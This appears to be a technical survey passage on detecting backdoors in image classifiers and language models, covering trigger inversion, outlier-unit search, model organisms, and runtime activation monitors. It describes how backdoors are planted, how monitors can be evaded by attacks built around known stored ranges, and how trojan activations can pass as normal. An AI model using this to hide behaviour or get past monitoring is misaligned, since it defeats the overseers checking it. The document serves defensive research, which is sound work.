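Trigger inversion can flag a model without anyone understanding the pattern it finds. Casper, Li and colleagues asked whether synthesised pictures help people identify a trigger. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet50 image classifier by training it briefly on altered data, using triggers that most people could recognise.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | How often they worked (%) |
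|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92 to 98 |
| Style applied to the whole picture | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82 to 100 |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31 to 43 |

For example, the network learned to label photographs containing a fork as "cicada". The researchers consider this third kind the most realistic, because ordinary networks learn similar associations, such as between forks and food.

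They compared seven existing methods and two new ones:

- Four were forms of feature visualisation. They targeted either the output unit for the affected class or neurons that strongly influenced it, and represented the picture either as Fourier waves or as the output of a small network.
- TABOR is a successor to Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the pattern.
- One method optimised an adversarial patch, a small image that causes a wrong answer when pasted into other photographs.
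- Two methods produced such patches with an image generator. One adjusted the generator's internal activations and the other, which was new, retrained the generator.
- SNAFUE, also new, looked for natural images that the network processed in much the same way as the synthetic patches.

Each method produced ten pictures per backdoor. For each method, a separate group of 100 people viewed its pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5 per cent of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine methods together.

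The best single method led people to the right answer 49 per cent of the time. TABOR and both Fourier versions of feature visualisation showed no convincing success. Visualising the class unit with a small network was among the best methods, along with the two generator methods and SNAFUE. Whether visualising the same unit gave a useful picture therefore depended on how the search represented the image.

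Visualising the influential neurons worked less well than visualising the class unit. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network uses many neurons together to recognise a trigger, and that pictures of single neurons add distracting details. People did best overall when they saw all nine sets of pictures, though the difference was not statistically significant.

None of the methods revealed the style triggers. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) explains that trigger inversion has this problem because existing methods assumed the trigger was a fixed pattern of pixels. A style changes each picture differently, so elephant skin applied to a ladle and to a piano has no common patch that a mask could isolate.

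Casper and colleagues also tested 16 methods that highlight the parts of a picture that influenced the network's answer. Their task was easier because the pictures already contained a trigger patch, but most of the methods still struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector did.

### Four secret triggers

The same network also contained four backdoors whose triggers the researchers had kept secret. These backdoors became part of a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on trustworthy machine learning (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). Entrants could try to beat the 49 per cent record on the 12 known backdoors, identify the secret triggers by any means, or both.

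Yun and colleagues set a new record on the known backdoors by improving the method that retrains an image generator. Their entry, RFLA-Gen2, penalised patches that looked like the target class. It also compared the infected network's predictions with those of a clean one. For the secret backdoors, the five entries made these guesses:

| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
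|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted all four answers from the first two entries. This is stronger evidence than the multiple-choice test because the entrants had no list of options. The result is also notable because the secret triggers worked only 18 to 40 per cent of the time, far less often than a typical planted patch.

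Prototype Generation came closest to ordinary feature visualisation. Tagade and Rumbelow optimised pictures for the class unit with only weak constraints and a diversity term. They found that maximising the logit tended to obscure the trigger with the normal features of the class. A picture that maximises "drum" can show a drum, since that raises the score more reliably than the trigger, a carrot. They got better results by changing the objective, but the normal features still dominated many pictures.

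TextCAVs, by Nicolson, tests concepts described in words instead of generating pictures. It uses the image-and-text model CLIP to translate words into directions in the network's activation space, then measures how sensitive a class score is to each direction. Nicolson ranked concepts by how much more they affected the infected network than a clean ImageNet network. "Drumstick" might affect the "drum" score in both, but "carrot" should stand out only in the infected one. The method needs a suitable clean network, which someone inspecting an unfamiliar model may not have.

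Casper, Yun and colleagues conclude that people can now use these tools to find patch and natural-object triggers, but that style triggers are still hard to find.

### Looking for units that don't fit

All of these searches start from a class and look for what leads to it. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from the units inside the network and looks for any that differ from the rest. A classifier of everyday objects needs units that detect fur and wheels, but it shouldn't need one that detects watermarks.

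DORA first uses Fourier-based feature visualisation to make a few pictures for each unit in a layer. It then runs every picture through the network and records how strongly all the units in the layer respond. For unit *i*, this gives a list $r_i$ of the average activations that its pictures cause. The distance between two units depends on the angle between their lists:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_i, r_j)}.$$

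Suppose a layer has a dog unit, a wolf unit and a text unit. The dog pictures produce average activations of 10, 8 and 0 in these units, the wolf pictures 7, 9 and 1, and the text pictures 0, 1 and 10. The distance between dog and wolf is about 0.12, and between dog and text about 0.68. An outlier test then flags the units that are most isolated compared with their neighbours.

The method needs no dataset, which can help when the available images lack the concept a unit responds to. One unit in CLIP responds to *Star Wars*, but ImageNet contains no images from the films, so the unit's top ImageNet photographs suggested the wrong concept, while the optimised picture showed the right one. The distances can be useful even if people don't recognise the pictures, but people do need to recognise them to interpret the flagged units.

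In a controlled test, Bykov and colleagues trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then tried to pick out the digit units as outliers. The two versions of DORA's distance had average AUCs of 0.89 and 0.76 over five outlier tests. Standard measures that compare units' activations on a dataset scored between 0.71 and 0.80. Bykov and colleagues used the lower-scoring version of DORA's distance on ResNet18, the first widely used network they examined.

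| Network | Outliers at the first threshold | What some of them detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 6 | Chinese characters (one unit) |
| MobileNetV2 | 13 | Chinese characters (four units) |
| DenseNet121 | 10 | Chinese characters (one unit) |
| CLIP ResNet50 | 6 | White backgrounds (one unit) |

The researchers checked several of these interpretations on photographs with and without artificial watermarks. The ResNet18 unit distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.94, and neighbouring units that DORA had not flagged were also sensitive to the watermarks. When the researchers lowered the threshold for DenseNet121, they also found a detector of Latin text. Its AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81 after they retrained the whole network on chest X-rays. A hospital that adapted this network could therefore end up with a text detector without knowing it.

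Most of the flagged units were not clearly faults. In CLIP, the other five outliers seemed to detect rare but natural things, so DORA provides a shortlist for someone to inspect. It can also miss faults. If many units respond to watermarks, those units no longer stand out, and a polysemantic unit's average activations may hide one of the things it detects. If a model comes from an untrusted source, its developer may also have manipulated the visualisations that DORA relies on.

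### Triggers made of words

In a classifier with 1,000 classes, an investigator can search for a trigger for each one. A language model has no such list of possible outputs, so the investigator often doesn't know what behaviour to look for. One way round this is to give every output a score. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for the sequence of tokens *m* that makes the output most harmful when placed before an ordinary prompt *x*:

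$$m^* = \arg\max_m\; \text{Maliciousness}\big(\mathcal{L}(m \oplus x)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the language model and ⊕ joins the two pieces of text. The search can find only what the scoring function counts as harmful. A backdoor that makes the model praise a particular politician might get a low score.

An investigator with a particular response in mind can search for a trigger by building it one token at a time. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) ranks single tokens by how well they produce the response, keeps the best few and extends them. It excludes or penalises tokens ordinarily linked to the response, such as "wonderful" in a model that labels film reviews, which leads to "positive" without any backdoor. Recovering part of a trigger may be enough to detect the backdoor.

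Longer triggers are harder to recover. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several methods on language models that classify text. Some older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" only in some settings. They fell furthest behind the study's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses a language model to propose triggers and revise them based on the infected model's responses. Retraining infected models on the generated triggers cut the backdoors' success rate by 76.2 per cent on average.

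A method called BAIT got the best result in TrojAI's language-model rounds. It searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model output "Michael! He is the best!" Training on this sentence makes each word more likely to follow the ones before it, so if someone adds "Michael" after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word, adding it after many harmless prompts, and checks whether the same continuation is highly probable across them.

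In the programme's final report, BAIT's developers say it reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models, about half of which had backdoors. Five methods that searched for the trigger and output at the same time averaged 0.61. But BAIT relies on a fixed target sentence, which a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code doesn't have. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved security problem, and point out that a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

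Another shortcut is to extract training data from the model itself. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner samples text from a suspect model without a prompt, in case memorised examples of the trigger appear. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have activated it.

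### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

Success at finding planted faults matters only if real faults are similarly easy to find. Casper, Li and colleagues warn that real faults may be harder to find, because planting a backdoor tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the response.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk matters. A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known fault or quirk. The team gave small language models three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines when discussing military subjects. They trained 61 models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

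Most methods added the quirk after the model's normal training. The most realistic one mixed it into the stage of that training where the model learns to prefer some answers to others. The team also made 96 more models by distillation, which trains a fresh model on the answers of a model that already has the quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues then tried four interpretability tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in the distilled ones. For models with the quirk mixed into normal training, the average was 10.8 per cent. Stronger behaviour doesn't explain these gaps, because the models showed their quirks about equally often. They suggest that the usual training texts have an unnatural style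 that leaves traces in the model, whereas a distilled model learns from ordinary-sounding answers.

Adding unrelated text to the training data is a common way to make a planted quirk more realistic, but it did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using the oracles, the added text substantially lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. The strongest results also generally required a reference model without the quirk, as TextCAVs did.

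None of the four tools searches for preferred inputs, and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages don't apply to image classifiers. But the study does raise a problem for the image benchmark, because Casper, Li and colleagues planted all their backdoors by briefly retraining a finished network, and a fault that arose during the original training might be harder to find, even with the same trigger.

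Making planted faults realistic also takes more than matching how often they appear. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that the altered model should keep its general abilities, and that its text and activations should look normal on unrelated prompts. It reviews earlier studies, including the one by Szablewski and colleagues, and reports that most measured little beyond how often the planted behaviour occurred.

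Models can develop faults that behave like backdoors without anyone planting them. The TrojAI programme found these "natural trojans" in models that had learned misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Some false positives may therefore reflect real weaknesses. Wang, Yao and colleagues argue that inputs were easier to push into the uninfected classes flagged by Neural Cleanse than into other classes. A buyer checking only for tampering would count these detections as errors, but they would matter to a buyer who wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the network.

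### Finding a fault and confirming one

The tests also differ in how much the investigator knows at the start. At one extreme, *LLM Forensics* (2026) starts with a known trigger. It studies language models that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a fixed sequence of tokens, and finds sparse autoencoder features that separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. This helps to explain a known backdoor, but nobody could have chosen those features without examples of the trigger. Some of the features that detected the trigger did not control the switch in language.

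| Test | What the investigator receives | What remains to be found |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM Forensics* | The trigger | The features that respond to it |
| Twelve known backdoors | The affected class and eight possible triggers | The right option |
| Four secret backdoors | The affected class and the kind of trigger | The object |
| Neural Cleanse | Clean, labelled images | Whether there is a backdoor, its class and a working trigger |
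| DORA on existing networks | The network | Suspicious units and what they detect |

Only the last two tests resemble the situation of someone who has just downloaded a model. Neural Cleanse still assumes a particular kind of fault, a small pattern that makes the network predict one class. DORA assumes less, but its results need more interpretation. At the first threshold it flagged 35 units in four networks, and Bykov and colleagues identified seven of them as detectors of Chinese characters or white backgrounds.

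Even DORA's clearest success was partly a rediscovery, because other researchers had already reported that ImageNet classifiers associate Chinese watermarks with the class "carton". DORA found the watermark detectors without using this information, which shows that the method can lead to a real fault. But because people already knew that Chinese characters in a picture might matter, the result is weaker evidence that they would have recognised a fault nobody had described before.

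An investigator who already suspects that carrots affect the model's output can test the idea by pasting them into photographs, much as Bykov and colleagues did with watermarks. The search is most useful earlier, when the investigator would never have thought of carrots without it.

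## How does a runtime monitor use unit activations?

A runtime monitor can store how a network's units behave on the training data and raise an alarm when a live input makes them behave differently. This doesn't require any idea of what fault to look for, which someone inspecting a model offline usually needs. The monitor detects only unusual unit behaviour, which its designers hope will often coincide with unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers.

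### Storing patterns of on and off

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduced each unit's activation to one bit. They watched a layer near the output whose neurons replace negative values with zero. A neuron with a positive activation counts as on (1) and a neuron at zero counts as off (0), so the layer's response to a photograph becomes a string of ones and zeros. They built and used the monitor as follows:

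1. After training, run all the training photographs through the finished network again.
2. For each photograph that the network classifies correctly, store the layer's pattern under that class.
3. Choose a tolerance γ, and add every pattern that differs from a stored one in at most γ positions. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
4. In use, look up the live pattern in the store for the class the network has just predicted, and raise an alarm if it isn't there.

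Suppose the layer has four units, the training photographs of cats produced the patterns 1101, 1100 and 0101, and the tolerance is 1. The network classifies two new photographs as cats.

| Live pattern | Distance to 1101 | Distance to 1100 | Distance to 0101 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1001 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Accepted |
| 0010 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Alarm |

Four units have 16 possible patterns. With a tolerance of 0, the monitor accepts only the three stored patterns. With a tolerance of 1 it accepts 10, and with a tolerance of 2 it accepts 15, which makes it nearly useless.

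A layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, so the monitor can't keep them in a plain list. Cheng and colleagues used a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that a computer follows one unit at a time. Lookup time grows only in proportion to the number of units, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so in larger layers the team monitored only the units with the most influence on the class score.

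The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the 40 units of the last layer before the output. The network misclassified 1.19 per cent of the validation images, which it was not trained on. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this error rate and the two columns before them.

| Tolerance | Images flagged (%) | Flagged images that were errors (%) | Errors caught (%) | Correct answers flagged (%) |
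|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66 | 10.70 | 69 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 2.01 | 21.89 | 37 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 31.66 | 16 | 0.4 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise that with a tolerance of 2 the monitor raises no alarm 99.4 per cent of the time, and that almost a third of its alarms correspond to actual errors by the network. But at that tolerance it misses about five errors in six. Catching most errors requires a tolerance of 0, which produces a false alarm on one correct answer in 14.

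A second test used images of German traffic signs. The monitor covered only the stop sign and checked 21 of the 84 units in the last layer before the output. With a tolerance of 0, it flagged a third of the images. With a tolerance of 3, it flagged 4.58 per cent, and the network had misclassified just over half of these.

An alarm guarantees only that no correctly classified training photograph of the predicted class produced a pattern within the tolerance, so the network's answer may still be right.

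### Storing the range of each unit

A single bit discards most of the information in an activation. Activations of 0.1 and 100 both count as 1, while a change from 0 to 0.01 flips the bit. For each class, the monitor in *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) stores the lowest and highest activation that each unit reached on correctly classified training images. In the paper's worked example, one unit's activations range from 0 to 0.04 across five images of a class, and another's range from 0.27 to 0.39. These two ranges form a rectangle, and with more units the ranges form a box in more dimensions. The monitor accepts an input only if all its activations lie inside the box for the predicted class.

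One box per class often accepts too many combinations of activations. Suppose that close-ups of cats give two units activations near (1, 9), and photographs of whole cats give activations near (9, 1). A single box then covers everything from 1 to 9 on both units and accepts (9, 9), although no cat image has produced that combination. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the training images of each class into clusters with similar activations and draw a box around each cluster.

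A range monitor never rejects an image used to build it. Adding training images can only enlarge the boxes, so it reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Henzinger and colleagues point out that lying inside a box doesn't prove that an input belongs to the class, and suggest running another kind of detector alongside the monitor.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) tested monitors on the last four layers of a digit classifier, using 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised very few false alarms, but their main weakness was that they accepted many of the pictures of clothing. Dividing the training images into more clusters made the boxes smaller and caught more of the clothing. But if there are so many clusters that each box contains a single training image, the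 monitor rejects nearly every new image.

Wu and colleagues also built boxes from the training images that the network had misclassified. If a live input falls inside both kinds of box, the monitor returns "uncertain" instead of accepting it. If many inputs get this verdict, either the boxes are too large or the network doesn't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Fitting a bell curve to each unit

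A single odd training photograph can stretch a unit's range. If a unit's activations on cats mostly lie between 2 and 6 but one photograph produces 15, a range monitor will accept anything up to 15. A Gaussian monitor instead calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a unit's activations for each class, and treats an activation as normal if it lies in

$$[\mu - k\sigma,\ \mu + k\sigma].$$

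If the activations follow a bell curve, this interval contains about 95 per cent of them when *k* is close to 2. Among thousands of photographs, one that produces an extreme activation barely changes the interval.

The monitor counts the units outside their intervals and raises an alarm when the count passes a threshold. It allows some units to be outside because this also happens with ordinary inputs. If a layer had 100 independent units, each inside its interval 95 per cent of the time, all 100 would be inside for only 0.6 per cent of ordinary inputs.

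Cheng and colleagues, in their 2023 tutorial on runtime monitors, object to assuming without checking that activations follow a bell curve. In a bell curve, 99.7 per cent of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, but for an arbitrary distribution Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 89 per cent do. A false positive rate calculated from the bell curve could therefore be much too low, so measuring the rate on new images is safer.

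Treating each unit separately also ignores how units vary together. If two units always rise and fall together between 2 and 6, the pair (2, 6) is unfamiliar even though each value is normal. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by clustering the activations first, as in the range monitor, and then fitting the intervals within each cluster.

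The tests used two networks, and the monitors watched the last layer before the output in each. One network classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cars and birds, and the other classified traffic signs. Each threshold was set so that the monitor raised an alarm on about 10 per cent of correctly classified familiar images. Unfamiliar images counted only if the network got them wrong. The table shows the percentage of each kind of image that the monitors caught.

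| Network | Images that should raise an alarm | No clusters | Three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Familiar but misclassified | 5.2 | 21.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 19.0 | 39.0 |
| Traffic signs | Familiar but misclassified | 21.7 | 49.9 |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 photographs | 53.9 | 75.0 |

A monitor that raised alarms at random on 10 per cent of images would catch 10 per cent of the errors. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the monitor without clusters caught a smaller share than that. Clustering clearly helped, but the monitor with clusters still missed about four out of five errors.

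Hashemi and colleagues also tried fitting one bell curve to all the units jointly, which captures how they vary together. Without any clusters, the joint curve caught 24.2 per cent of the familiar CIFAR-10 errors and 57 per cent of the traffic signs, both higher than with three clusters of separate curves. Adding clusters made it perform worse.

The monitor also doesn't need every unit. Using only the quarter of the units with the most influence on the predicted class, it detected 19.6 per cent of the familiar CIFAR-10 errors, compared with 21.7 per cent using the full layer.

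### Allowing for small changes in the input

Monitors that work on standard image collections can raise too many alarms in a physical setting. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network chose a vehicle's path from camera images. Small changes in daylight moved activations outside the stored values.

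The remedy is to store a safety margin. For each training image, the method uses the network's own arithmetic to calculate the lowest and highest activation that each unit could have if every input value changed by up to Δ. For example, the earlier neuron *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ has an activation of 1 for the training input (0.2, 0.1). If each input value can change by up to 0.05, the activation can change by up to 3 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.35, so the monitor stores the range from 0.65 to 1.35. In a pattern monitor, a unit that could be either on or off within this margin gets a wildcard that matches both.

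For deeper layers, the computer passes such intervals through the network one layer at a time. The resulting intervals may be wider than necessary but are never too narrow, so Cheng could prove that the monitor raises no alarm on any input within Δ of a training input. The proof does not cover how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor misses because of the wider intervals.

On the race track, the false positive rate fell from 0.62 to 0.125 per cent. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, though Cheng gives no figure for that rate. A car that processes ten images a second would have one false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. Some of the monitors on the track had no false positives, but they also gave few warnings.

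### Pictures with many objects

A photograph of a street may contain a dozen cars and pedestrians, so the monitor has no single predicted class whose stored values it can look up. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022) fitted one Gaussian interval per unit to street scenes in general, without separating them by class. They reasoned that most of each picture shows the same kind of setting, and that a pedestrian affects only the units covering a small part of it.

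They fitted the intervals to 500 images from Cityscapes, the street-scene dataset used to train the object detector PolyYolo, and then counted how many units fell outside their intervals on each of 100 further images. A live image's *p*-value is the share of those 100 images with at least as high a count. For example, if three of them have at least as many unusual units as the live image, its *p*-value is 0.03. The monitor raises an alarm at values up to about 0.05, and the developer can choose this threshold according to roughly how many false alarms are acceptable.

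The table shows how many of 100 images triggered an alarm when the monitor watched each of the last two layers before the output.

| Images | Last layer | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| New Cityscapes images | 3 | 6 |
| Cityscapes with mild random noise | 7 | 9 |
| Cityscapes with stronger random noise | 91 | 92 |
| Cityscapes with the weakest adversarial changes | 65 | 61 |
| Two other collections of driving scenes | 100 | 100 |

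The monitor raised few more alarms on images with the mild noise than on clean images, even though the noise greatly reduced the number of objects PolyYolo detected. Hashemi and colleagues consider these misses less critical because the network still found large objects, but missing a distant pedestrian might be critical.

The perfect score on the other driving scenes is also ambiguous. One of these collections, KITTI, shows a German city from a moving vehicle, much as Cityscapes does, so the monitor may have responded to the different camera. The table doesn't show whether PolyYolo made mistakes on those images. If the aim is to detect errors, some of the alarms may therefore be false positives.

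### Comparison with a confidence score

A monitor can instead use the network's output rather than its unit activations. A classifier already produces a probability for each class, so the monitor can raise an alarm when the highest one is low. This needs no stored activations and almost no extra computation. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) describes this as the baseline method, based on the observation that well-trained networks tend to give higher scores to familiar inputs than to unfamiliar ones.

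However, networks can also be confident about kinds of input that were not in their training data. In a tutorial, Cheng and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, and it assigned about 4,000 of them a probability between 0.95 and 1 of being a particular digit. When the raw scores were divided by 3 before being converted to probabilities, an alarm triggered by probabilities below 0.6 could distinguish most of the clothing from digits. Because this simple adjustment can catch much of what the plain score misses, an activation monitor needs to beat the adjusted score as well.

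Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, compared a confidence score with two activation monitors. One was the range monitor with clusters. The other measured how far the activations *p* lie from the centre *c* of a cluster,

$$d = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the radius of the cluster's box for unit *i*. If a unit's centre is 5 and its radius is 2, an activation of 8 gives 1.5. The largest such value over all the units is the distance, and the monitor raises an alarm when even the nearest cluster for the predicted class is too far away.

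Each network was trained on about half the classes in a collection and then shown a stream of images from all of them. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm, a person supplied the correct label, and the network gradually learned the new classes. The table shows the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over five runs. The confidence monitor raised an alarm when the network's highest class probability fell below 0.9.

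| Collection | Confidence score | Ranges | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Letters and digits (EMNIST) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The range monitor lost to the confidence score on three of the five collections, so reading activations is not an advantage in itself. The distance monitor won on four, but it had the advantage of adjusting its thresholds when the person's labels showed that too many alarms were false, while the other two kept fixed rules. In a separate test on digits, it did worse when its threshold couldn't change.

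The figures would be lower in most real uses, where unfamiliar images are rarer. About half the images in the stream came from unknown classes at first, so even random alarms were right about half the time on digits. The figures also don't show how many unfamiliar images the monitors missed.

### Newer monitors and their costs

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, a survey by Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), compares monitors that use a network's input, internal activations or output. It concludes that no single monitor covers every safety risk. Input monitors catch obvious anomalies but are less reliable on subtler ones. Output monitors are simple, but the network's overconfidence makes them less reliable. The survey rates internal monitors highest for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but notes that they often need a lot of computation.

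A monitor's memory and computing needs depend on its design. A method that compares each live input with the activations of many training images must store and search those activations. A range monitor stores only a lower and an upper bound per unit for each box. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) reduces storage further by using one range per unit for all classes. It sets each range after leaving out a small share of the most extreme activations at each end, and uses the number of units outside their ranges as the anomaly score.

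On 12 tabular datasets, such as weather and housing records, this range check took about 2 milliseconds on average, not counting the network's own calculations. The method closest to it in accuracy, a separate network trained to reconstruct normal data, took about 100 times as long. The average AUC was at least 0.79 for the range check and 0.76 for the reconstruction network.

Hinkamp and colleagues also monitored 17,664 units in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The check separated ImageNet photographs from a mixture of astronomical images and animal-themed optical illusions with an AUC of 0.97. Isolation Forest, an older general-purpose anomaly detector, scored 0.66 on the mixture, though it was slightly better on the illusions alone. Both sets of unfamiliar images came from outside ImageNet's subject matter, so the result doesn't show how the check would handle a dog breed missing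 from the training data.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) extended the range monitor to convolutional layers in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. In these layers, a channel's activation is a map, and a feature such as an ear may appear anywhere on it. Storing a range for every position would make the monitor too sensitive to where objects are. They therefore stored three ranges for each channel, covering the lowest value in the map, the highest value, and the share of positions with a positive value. An input's score is the number of ranges it violates. They tested both easy and hard cases.

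For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.94 for very different images, such as digits and textures, and 0.91 for other small photographs of everyday things. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the AUCs were 0.88 and 0.77. An AUC of 0.77 means that a familiar photograph gets a higher anomaly score than an unfamiliar one in almost a quarter of pairs.

The best layers to watch depend on what the monitor should catch, so watching only layers near the output, as early monitors tended to do, is not always best. On CIFAR-100, adding ranges from four groups of convolutional layers to those from the last layer before the output raised the AUC for very different images from 0.83 to 0.90, but lowered it for similar ones from 0.80 to 0.76. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that earlier layers respond to edges, colours and textures, which similar photographs share. The survey by Schotschneider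 and colleagues describes work on missed objects in laser scans of roads, where earlier layers detected errors better than the final one.

### What the alarm tells the operator

An alarm from any of these monitors means that the network's internal activations are unlike those stored for normal inputs. It doesn't identify the cause, which could be a new kind of object, a dirty lens, an adversarial change, or a harmless photograph taken from an odd angle. The network itself could also be faulty. *TERMon* (2026) notes that flipping a small number of bits in a network's stored weights can severely reduce its accuracy, and such a fault could make an ordinary photograph produce unusual activations.

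A list of the units outside their ranges wouldn't explain the alarm either, unless someone knew what those units respond to. None of these designs uses that knowledge or needs a visualisation of any unit. Shuffling the units in the same way in both the network and the monitor's store wouldn't change the alarms.

The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence. An attacker who knows the stored ranges can use the same gradients as activation maximisation to search for an adversarial change that keeps every activation inside them. *TERMon* reports that attacks designed around a known detection rule have repeatedly defeated detectors of adversarial examples.

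A runtime monitor can miss harmful behaviour on familiar inputs even when nobody tries to evade it. Suppose the attacker planted the checkerboard backdoor by adding photographs of cats with a checkerboard, labelled "dog", to the training data. When the developer runs that data through the network again to build the monitor, the network classifies these photographs as dogs, which matches their labels. The monitor therefore stores their activations as normal for dogs and later accepts the checkerboard. Building the monitor from separate, trusted photographs would avoid storing the trigger's activations, but it wouldn't help with a fault that occurs on ordinary photographs. For example, if a classifier recognises cartons by their watermarks, the watermarks produce familiar activations every time.

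## Does knowing what a unit responds to make a better alarm?

Knowing what a network's units respond to could help a monitor catch faults that produce familiar activations. For example, once an analyst has found a unit that detects watermarks, a monitor can raise an alarm whenever that unit is active, even if its activity is familiar.

To build an alarm from a unit, the analyst finds the inputs that activate it most strongly, names what they have in common, sets a threshold, and has the monitor raise an alarm when a live input pushes the activation above it. In tests on language models, alarms based on neurons chosen for their meaning generally beat keyword searches but usually do worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which work even if nobody knows what any unit means.

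### From a preferred input to a threshold

Suppose the passages that most strongly activate a neuron are all phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. An analyst names the neuron the phishing neuron and uses it to monitor requests to a language model. The activations in this table are invented.

| Request | Harmful? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Write a phishing email that steals bank passwords | Yes | 9 |
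| Write a quiz that teaches staff to spot phishing | No | 6 |
| Write a note from the IT team asking staff to reply with their passwords | Yes | 4 |
| Write a reminder to renew a library card | No | 1 |

A threshold of 8 flags only the blunt request, while a threshold of 3 flags both harmful requests but also the quiz. The neuron's name is accurate, but no threshold classifies all four correctly, because the neuron responds to the subject of phishing, and whether a request is harmful depends on its purpose.

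The analyst would not have seen this problem in the preferred inputs, because they all come from the top of the neuron's range. Cammarata gives real examples of neurons that respond weakly to loosely related material. A Titanic neuron does so for stories of other voyages and for steam engines, and a Trump neuron for MAGA hats and people connected with him. Tigges and colleagues likewise found that the more strongly a neuron was activated, the more precisely they could describe its behaviour. A name based on the strongest activations may therefore be too narrow for activations near the threshold.

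A high threshold avoids this problem, but it may have to be very high. The 97th percentile might seem a natural choice, because a neuron's strongest activations matter most to the model. But the neuron has a separate activation for every token, and 3 per cent of tokens exceed that threshold. If tokens were independent, the chance that a 100-token request contained at least one of them would be

$$1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95.$$

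Flagging only 1 per cent of such requests would require a threshold near the 99.99th percentile. The real figures would be less extreme, because neighbouring tokens often activate a neuron together. At such a high threshold, the preferred inputs are a good guide to what sets off the alarm, but the monitor misses every harmful request that activates the neuron less strongly.

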